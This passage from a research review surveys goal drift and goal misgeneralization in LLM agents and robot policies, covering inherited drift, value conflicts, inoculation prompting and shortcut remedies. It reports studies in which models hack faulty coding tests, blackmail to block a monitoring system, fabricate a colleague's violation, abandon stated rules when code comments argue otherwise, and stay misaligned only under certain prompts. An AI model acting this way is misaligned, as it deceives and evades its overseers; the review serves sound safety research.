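On their own, all the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted 30 steps of pressure almost perfectly. To give these models a more realistic history to copy, the researchers let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and then had a newer model take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the system goal. When GPT-4o-mini's history also included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1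 reliably returned to the system goal.

Many of the other models in that test identified the goal correctly but carried it out incompletely. They put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Some of this apparent drift occurs because the prompt leaves part of the goal implicit. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently when its prompt mentioned that the budget included existing holdings, but had trouble following it when the prompt did not.

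A further experiment separated the influence of the prompt from that of the history more clearly. After the models had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers rewrote the system prompt so that its only goal was to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. For the models that did not switch, the record of past actions had more influence than the stated goal and in effect served as a goal signal.

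If training rarely includes histories in which the agent has made mistakes, following the system prompt and continuing its earlier behavior earn the same reward in nearly every episode. Inherited drift would then be a case of goal misgeneralization. A developer could test this explanation by training the agent on histories that contain mistakes and rewarding it for correcting them. If drift persisted in new histories after plenty of such training, the explanation would look doubtful.

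The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent prioritizes patients in an emergency room, and most models recovered from an inherited history there. The system goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. A low drift score in this test means that the agent kept to the insurance rule even as critically ill patients died, so resistance to drift is desirable only if the goal in the prompt is.

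Researchers also use "drift" for failures that involve no outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to a subgoal that takes over from the main task, as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has, or a checking agent rejects correct answers because it accepts only what is beyond doubt. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates *commitment drift*, in which the goal is missing from the agent's later inputs, from *binding drift*, in which the goal is still present but the model loses track of what the goal refers to. Repeating the goal would help an agent whose later inputs omit it, but it would not obviously help the models in the investment fund, whose inputs included the system prompt throughout.

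### Values that compete with the prompt

An agent also brings preferences from its training to each task, much as maze agents kept preferences from an earlier stage of training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these preferences can override an instruction. Coding agents worked through 12 programming tasks under a system prompt rule that favoured one value over another. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with each of three models.

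One rule favoured speed over security and told the agent to rely on stored login data instead of rechecking each login, while comments in the code urged it to recheck. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and did so in every run by the ninth task. It showed no such trend when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also abandoned a rule that required them to export user data without anonymising it, but only when comments argued for privacy. When told to anonymise the data, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported the raw records after reading comments about accuracy, and it said so in its messages.

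Without any comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 still increasingly failed to follow a rule about writing passwords into the code. Another language model checked these runs for deliberate violations and found none. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these were capability failures.

The deliberate cases are hard to classify. If the developer rewarded the model for refusing to write insecure code whatever the prompt says, the agent that breaks the speed rule is doing what its training rewarded, and the conflict is between the developer's intentions and the user's. If the developer wanted the model to follow such rules when an authorised person sets them, the same behaviour is a fault. The fault is a misspecified reward if training gave higher scores for overriding such rules, and goal misgeneralization if training never included a legitimate one. The practical risk is the same in all these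 cases, because anyone who can add a comment to the code can invoke security or privacy to steer the agent away from its instructions.

### Inoculation prompting

Prompts used during training can change what a model learns. *Inoculation prompting* uses this to reduce unwanted behaviour. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour, trains the model as usual, and then removes the instruction. Two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, tested the method in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example responses.

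In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often wrote in capitals afterwards, but it answered in English once the instruction was removed.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model less. As a simplified example, suppose a single score z determines the probability p that the model answers in Spanish. Training on a Spanish answer raises log p, and the strength of the push towards Spanish is the slope of log p with respect to z, which is 1 − p. If p is 0.01 without the instruction, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the push towards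 those stays large. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as cutting the link between the faulty part of a training signal and the model's behaviour in use.

If this explanation is right, the meaning of the instruction should matter, and it does. Tan and colleagues worked with code that contained hidden security flaws. Models fine-tuned on such code often become *broadly misaligned*, giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misalignment, as did one that described the flaws. A similar instruction that did not mention any flaws had no effect. In another test, they first trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever its prompt was "You are Bob.", and that sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching test with "You are Alice." and capital letters worked less well.

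Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. However, none of their instructions made Qwen 2 base hack coding tests before training, yet the instructions still reduced the hacking it learned from examples. Perhaps they made hacks more likely, but not likely enough to appear. Even so, the researchers' method of choosing a good instruction failed for this model.

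Inoculation can also counter a misleading cue in the training data. Wichers and colleagues trained models to score restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. When they reversed this pattern in the test reviews, a model trained with an instruction describing the pattern was much more accurate than one trained without it. Describing the pattern in the training prompt apparently made the model rely less on it when the prompt no longer described it.

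### Inoculation in reinforcement learning, and its limits

Unlike those two papers, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested RL, where the model learns from its own responses. It used coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that honest solutions would fail. Llama 3.3 70B learned to hack nearly every time. It also became more willing to misbehave elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone to keep a monitoring system from being introduced or by making up a legal violation by a colleague.

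The model learned to hack because the reward was misspecified. But the training never rewarded blackmail, so the wider misbehaviour also depended on how the model generalised. The researchers repeated the training with the same reward, changing only the stated goal to match it. The model was now told that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking was acceptable. It still hacked, but its misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by another group that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

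They then tried to teach the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even when challenged. But after RL with the ordinary prompt, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, so the documents did not have the same effect as an explicit statement in the training prompt. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and bad behaviour.

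Khalifa and colleagues instructed a model to exploit the loophole in their puzzles during RL, which nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction. But the rate of honest solutions dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the hacks from the earlier fine-tuning data preserved honest performance better.

The technique also requires a developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance in order to describe it. Small changes in wording matter too. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Their preliminary results suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of their six models also became more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

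Inoculated models can also misbehave without such a request. Tan and colleagues found that some ordinary system prompts could still bring out the broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction looked much safer in standard tests but became misaligned again under some harmless system prompts. A test that uses only the default prompt would miss this misalignment.

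## Which changes to training or sampling make a policy follow its goal input?

Inoculation prompting changes only the wording of the training prompts. A developer can also change the episodes that a policy trains on, the training objective, or the calculation that turns a trained network's output into a movement. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on maze agents and robots.

### Several tasks in one scene

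The most direct remedy for a scene shortcut is to record several tasks in each scene, so that the images no longer reveal the instruction. Lian and colleagues call this the fundamental long-term solution, but say that recollecting existing robot data would be expensive. Instructions could also be much more varied. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

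Hou and Zhao also tried the remedy on π0.5. For 16 of the 59 new requests they had written for LIBERO scenes, they used a scripted controller to record about 150 demonstrations each. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on several mixtures of new and original tasks.

| Tasks in training | Tasks in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same one | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new ones | 0% | 28% |
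| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new ones | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new ones | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new ones | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The test tasks in every row were also training tasks, so the low scores are not failures to generalise. Hou and Zhao attribute the 90% to memorisation and the drop from 28% to 4% to dilution, since the new tasks made up only a ninth of the larger mixture. The score fell from 26.2% to 6.2% because some of the 16 requests resembled original tasks that π0.5 could already do, and it lost this ability when it trained without the original data. On all 59 new requests, the two models that trained on both kinds of data scored 22.8% and 20.4%, compared with 21.4% before fine-tuning. Their success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% and 85.5%.

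Hou and Zhao conclude that adding data of this kind has limited effect without better architectures and training methods. But they fine-tuned on a single graphics card with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the effect was limited by too little variety in the data or by too little training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how much variation a policy needs in three small maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour. Policies trained with ordinary RL learned the true goal once these levels made up about 1% of training in a game where cheese usually lay on a dish. The share needed was about 10% in the other two games, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests. Training for much longer helped only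 slightly in the dish game. The 2% of moved coins that largely corrected the CoinRun agents falls within this range, but there is no reason to expect one percentage to hold for every task.

### Training where the policy does worst

If the informative levels are rare, a training algorithm can search for them. Ordinary RL maximises the expected return over a fixed distribution Λ of levels:

maximise over π: E_{θ∼Λ} [ V(π;θ) ],

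where V(π;θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. The alternative uses *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

G(π;θ) = max_π′ V(π′;θ) − V(π;θ).

The *minimax expected regret* objective assumes that an adversary chooses the distribution of levels to make the policy's regret as large as possible, and looks for the policy that keeps this worst case small:

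minimise over π: max_Λ E_{θ∼Λ} [ G(π;θ) ].

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for a correct delivery, and the open door is at the right room in 99 of every 100 training episodes. A robot that follows open doors averages 0.99, so ordinary training can raise its average by only 0.01. Its regret in the remaining episode is 1, so an adversary that chooses levels by regret would train it only on that kind of episode until it learned to use the room number. Regret is a better criterion than low return because if every door is locked, all policies earn 0 and have no regret, so the adversary has no reason to choose that level.

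Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about *approximate* optimisation, because training rarely finds the exact optimum. Let ε be the shortfall from the optimum allowed in training, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. C is a number such that some policy optimal for the proxy has a loss greater than C in every distinguishing level.

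The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the highest expected return in training pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and therefore at most α on average during training. If α ≤ ε, this loss is within the tolerance ε, so the policy can be an acceptable result of training.

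According to the second theorem, every policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum has a regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof assumes that the policy observes which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within ε of this optimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε. This bound also holds in deployment, because the adversary could have chosen the same mix of levels.

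The first theorem establishes only that goal misgeneralization is possible. It contains no model of inductive bias, so it can't be used to predict whether training will produce the bad policy. The second theorem gives a guarantee, but it relies on the demanding assumptions that the adversary can generate every situation that will arise in deployment and that the reward is reliable in all of them. For example, if the delivery robot can earn its reward by bumping the button beside the door, minimax-regret training will help it do so in more kinds of corridor. But the designer does not need to know the proxy in advance.

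The policies in these experiments received no goal signal. The argument should extend to a goal-conditioned policy if each level includes the episode's goal, because the adversary can then pair any room number with any arrangement of doors. The experiments did not test this.

### When the search for hard levels fails

The experiments compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two existing methods that approximate the minimax-regret objective. One, PLR⊥, keeps a collection of levels where the policy's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels. Both need the best possible return in each level, which is usually unknown. One version of each method substituted the highest return the agent had achieved in the level, and another calculated the true maximum by solving the maze.

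In the corner game, all the regret-based methods learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

ACCEL with estimated regret, however, did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The distinguishing levels in that game had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return in them by chance. Its highest achieved return was therefore a poor estimate of the highest possible return, and the adversary did not favour the levels that would have corrected the policy.

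The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were absent from training, unless ACCEL's edits could create them. To use the method on the delivery robot, a designer would need a simulator that can shut the right door and open a wrong one, even if the designer does not know that open doors are the problem. Many robot policies learn from recorded demonstrations, with no simulator or reward to search with, and their developers have tried changing the training objective instead.

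### A likelihood ratio for the instruction

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues developed after finding how well a robot could do without instructions, compares two policies during training. One receives the image v and the instruction ℓ, and the other receives only the image. For a movement a, Bayes' rule gives

log [ π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v) ] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v).

The left side measures how much more likely the movement becomes when the policy receives the instruction. The right side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess from the image and movement together than from the image alone. Averaged over the data, the ratio equals the action-goal information, so this average is 0 if the image already reveals the instruction. Training on this ratio favours movements that give information about the instruction that the image does not.

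To estimate both policies with one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens that pass information from the vision-language model to the part that generates movements. A token in this model can collect information only from earlier tokens, so the learned tokens contain only visual information when they come before the instruction, and information from both the image and the instruction when they come after it. The network learns to predict the demonstrated movement in both arrangements, with an extra reward if the learned tokens make the instruction easier to predict. The researchers prevent the network from raising the ratio just by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image. The extra reward only approximates the formula because it uses the tokens that come before the instruction in place of the movement.

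On SimplerEnv, LangForce succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the standard model with the same base architecture. Adding only the learned tokens raised this to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new objective. Success at putting an eggplant in a basket rose from 54.2% to 79.2%, but success at stacking blocks, which needs precise control, rose only from 29.2% to 33.3%. On RoboCasa, the average rose from 47.8% to 52.6%.

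Lian and colleagues also trained a physical arm to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the standard model in 71. With a red block, a colour absent from training, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the standard model in 2. These success rates combine choosing the target with grasping it, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from following the instruction.

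### Making the scene harder to rely on

*Task scrubbing*, which Gerigk and colleagues introduced, targets the scene shortcut from the visual side. During training, a small classifier tries to guess the task from the network's encoding of the images. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce its error, but the algorithm reverses the sign of the gradient before passing it back to the image encoding. The encoding therefore changes in ways that make the task harder to guess.

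The researchers tested the method on their crossed episodes, using the largest difference in camera angle. The table shows averages over three random seeds, before and after scrubbing.

| Model | Success, crossed | Shortcuts, crossed | Success, angle as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
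| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The average for π0.5 combines two seeds for which scrubbing worked with a third that still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. On the physical two-armed robot, with both cup colour and background as misleading cues, SmolVLA-V1's success in crossed episodes rose from 0% to 100%, though this result comes from a single training run.

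Scrubbing leaves the cue in the image encoding. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a simple classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the encoding. Gerigk and colleagues propose that the part that generates movements learns to use the instruction because the instruction stays stable during training, while the visual signal for the task keeps changing.

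The method requires a task label for every demonstration and a separate value of w for each model. The researchers chose w partly by its effect on crossed episodes, and a developer who does not know the cue could not choose it that way. They tested only pairs of tasks. Having many tasks adds a further risk, because a can of soup may both reveal the task and be something the robot needs to see.

The tests also do not rule out the instruction shortcut. In the simulated bowl task, the bowls were in the same places as in training. On the two-armed robots, each instruction always corresponded to a movement to the left or the right. So a policy could pass by using the instruction to choose a memorized movement, as policy B did in the button room.

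### Copying sensitivity from a policy with nearby goals

When a policy's goals are states, the simplest response to the loss of goal sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues measured is to relabel often with nearby goals. Their method, *Sobolev bootstrapping*, instead trains a policy on goals at all distances, with help from a second policy that trains only on nearby goals.

It builds on an earlier method, SAW. If an action is the best one for reaching a waypoint on the best route to a distant goal, it is also the best action for the distant goal. SAW therefore trains the long-distance policy π(a|s,g) to choose the actions that the short-distance policy π_sub(a|s,s_g) chooses for a good waypoint s_g. Sobolev bootstrapping also penalises differences in how the two policies respond to small changes in the state:

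E [ ‖ ∂π(a|s,g)/∂s − ∂π_sub(a|s,s_g)/∂s ‖² ],

with more weight on good waypoints. It compares only the responses to the state, because the two policies receive different goals.

Adding this term to SAW raised success from 40% to 57% with two cubes, from 4% to 30% with three, and from 0% to 3% with four. When the task was to move one cube while the others stayed put, success rose from 18% to 74% with three cubes and from 2% to 35% with four. With a penalty on all sensitivity to the state, success in the three-cube version was at most 24%, so the benefit came from learning *which* parts of the state matter. In one episode that the researchers examined, the policy trained with the added term was sensitive mainly to the cube it had to move at each stage, while the sensitivity of the policy trained with SAW alone was spread across all the cubes.

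The policy also became more sensitive to its goal, including nearby goals, although the added term does not include goal sensitivity. This is evidence that the loss of goal sensitivity and the poor performance are connected, but it does not show how much goal sensitivity contributed, because the method changed both kinds of sensitivity at once.

The base algorithm still matters a lot. On one simulated puzzle, the new method succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 95% for a standard value-based method. Sobolev bootstrapping also requires considerably more computation, and some of its gains in navigation tasks may come from a change in the network architecture.

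### Training the movement part first

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy, APT, that begins by training a robot policy without any instructions. The part of a VLA that generates movements, its *action expert*, usually starts from random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that this random start favours visual shortcuts and sends back noisy gradients that damage the pretrained vision-language model.

APT therefore has two stages. In the first, the vision-language model stays fixed and the action expert learns to predict movements from images alone. In the second, the researchers add new layers to the action expert, give it access to the instruction, and train the whole policy on the full data. This may help because the policy has already learned much of what it can predict from images by the end of the first stage, so a larger share of the remaining loss depends on the instruction.

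The clearest evidence comes from a simulated pick-and-place task in which Xu and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without the first stage. The first stage raised success from 88% to 98% with familiar objects, from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, and from 34% to 58% when both the objects and the surroundings were unfamiliar. Layouts and camera angles varied in every test, so remembering a location would have helped the policy little.

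They also tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, with either the objects moved or the request changed. The table averages success over the four suites.

| Model | Objects moved | Request changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, vision-language model not fine-tuned | 20% | 18% |
| APT, whole model fine-tuned | 27% | 28% |

LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the request changed but worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on the instruction that it neglects the visual information needed to adapt to a new layout. But the models have different architectures and pretraining, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

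The π0.5 baseline is also in doubt. Zhang and colleagues tested the same kinds of changes on three of the four suites and found that when the request changed, π0.5 succeeded 29.6% of the time rather than about 1%. APT did hardly better, at 30.9%. When objects were moved, APT did worse, scoring 18.8% to π0.5's 31.7%. The controlled pick-and-place comparison does not depend on π0.5, so it is better evidence for APT than the LIBERO-PRO results.

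### Correcting the movement as the robot generates it

Guidance methods change what a finished policy does without retraining it. π0.5 generates a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in several steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment. A method called CAG also calculates the velocity without the instruction, v_∅, and exaggerates the difference:

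ṽ = v + w(v − v_∅).

This strengthens everything that the instruction does, including the direct pathway's pull towards an object's usual place. Zhang and colleagues' own method, *pathway-separated guidance*, treats the direct and grounding pathways separately. It measures the effect of each by blocking the pathway and subtracting the result from v. If v_g is the grounding effect and v_d the direct effect, the new velocity is

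ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d.

They set a to 5 and b to 1, which amplifies the grounding effect and removes the direct one.

A simplified one-dimensional example shows the difference. Positive numbers point to the object's new position and negative numbers to its old one. Suppose v_∅ is 0, grounding contributes +1, the direct pathway contributes −3, and the effects add, so v is −2. CAG with w = 1 gives −4, which sends the arm to the old position faster. Pathway-separated guidance gives −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, which sends the arm to the object.

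Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with the requested object moved. Pathway-separated guidance raised the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on that object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. With CAG, the figures were 26.6% and 16.4%. For the soup, CAG reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the wrong reaches ended at the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

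The method needs no coordinates or object detector, but it can amplify only the grounding that the policy already has. It did not help with barbecue sauce, whose name did not direct π0.5's attention to the right object. It would probably not help π0 much either, since blocking either of that model's pathways never produced a reach to a moved object. For objects moved more than 30 cm, guidance raised correct reaches from 24% to 50%. Replacing the grounding effect with a push in the exact direction of the object raised them to 81%, so the arm could often make the movement if it had a stronger signal.

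Guidance also requires extra computation at every step. The researchers chose a and b on 11 tasks whose starting states were also in the final evaluation, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

### Is greater sensitivity to the goal enough?

Several of these methods make a policy respond more strongly to its goal signal, and success often rises. Some sensitivity to the signal is necessary, because a policy that ignores it must fail at one of any two goals that require different actions in the same state. But sensitivity alone doesn't show that a policy is pursuing its goal, since a policy that uses the word "soup" to retrieve a remembered place is also sensitive to the instruction.

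If the soup never moves in training, this policy and one that goes to the soup itself give the demonstrated movement the same probability, so LangForce's ratio cannot distinguish them.

A policy may not follow its instruction even when the instruction has a high measured influence on it. Gerigk and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to scrubbing, which penalizes attention from the movement part to the images. They measured how far the network's final activity shifted when they changed the instruction and when they changed the camera angle. The penalty raised the instruction's share of the total shift above 90% in every model. It eliminated the shortcut in the two SmolVLA models reported, but π0 still used the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

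Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of change. The first two columns of numbers show how often the gripper first closed on the right target, averaged over three LIBERO-PRO suites. The last column shows task success in the original scenes. RSS also strengthens the instruction, but it requires training.

| Method | Right target, objects moved | Right target, request changed | Success, original tasks |
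|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.6% | 44.6% | 96.7% |
| π0.5 with CAG | 61.1% | 47.7% | 87.7% |
| π0.5 with pathway-separated guidance | 76.5% | 50.4% | 95.2% |
| APT | 54.9% | 50.1% | 96.1% |
| RSS | 78.7% | 58.8% | 96.6% |

CAG improved π0.5's response to changed requests but made it slightly worse at finding moved objects. RSS did well on both, so strengthening the whole instruction does not always strengthen the shortcut, though the comparison does not show how much RSS's training contributed. APT is a separate model, so its lower score with moved objects does not prove that its training method caused it. But APT and pathway-separated guidance scored almost the same on changed requests, at 50.1% and 50.4%, and differed by more than 20 points in how often they reached a moved object. A developer who tested only changed requests would have missed that difference.
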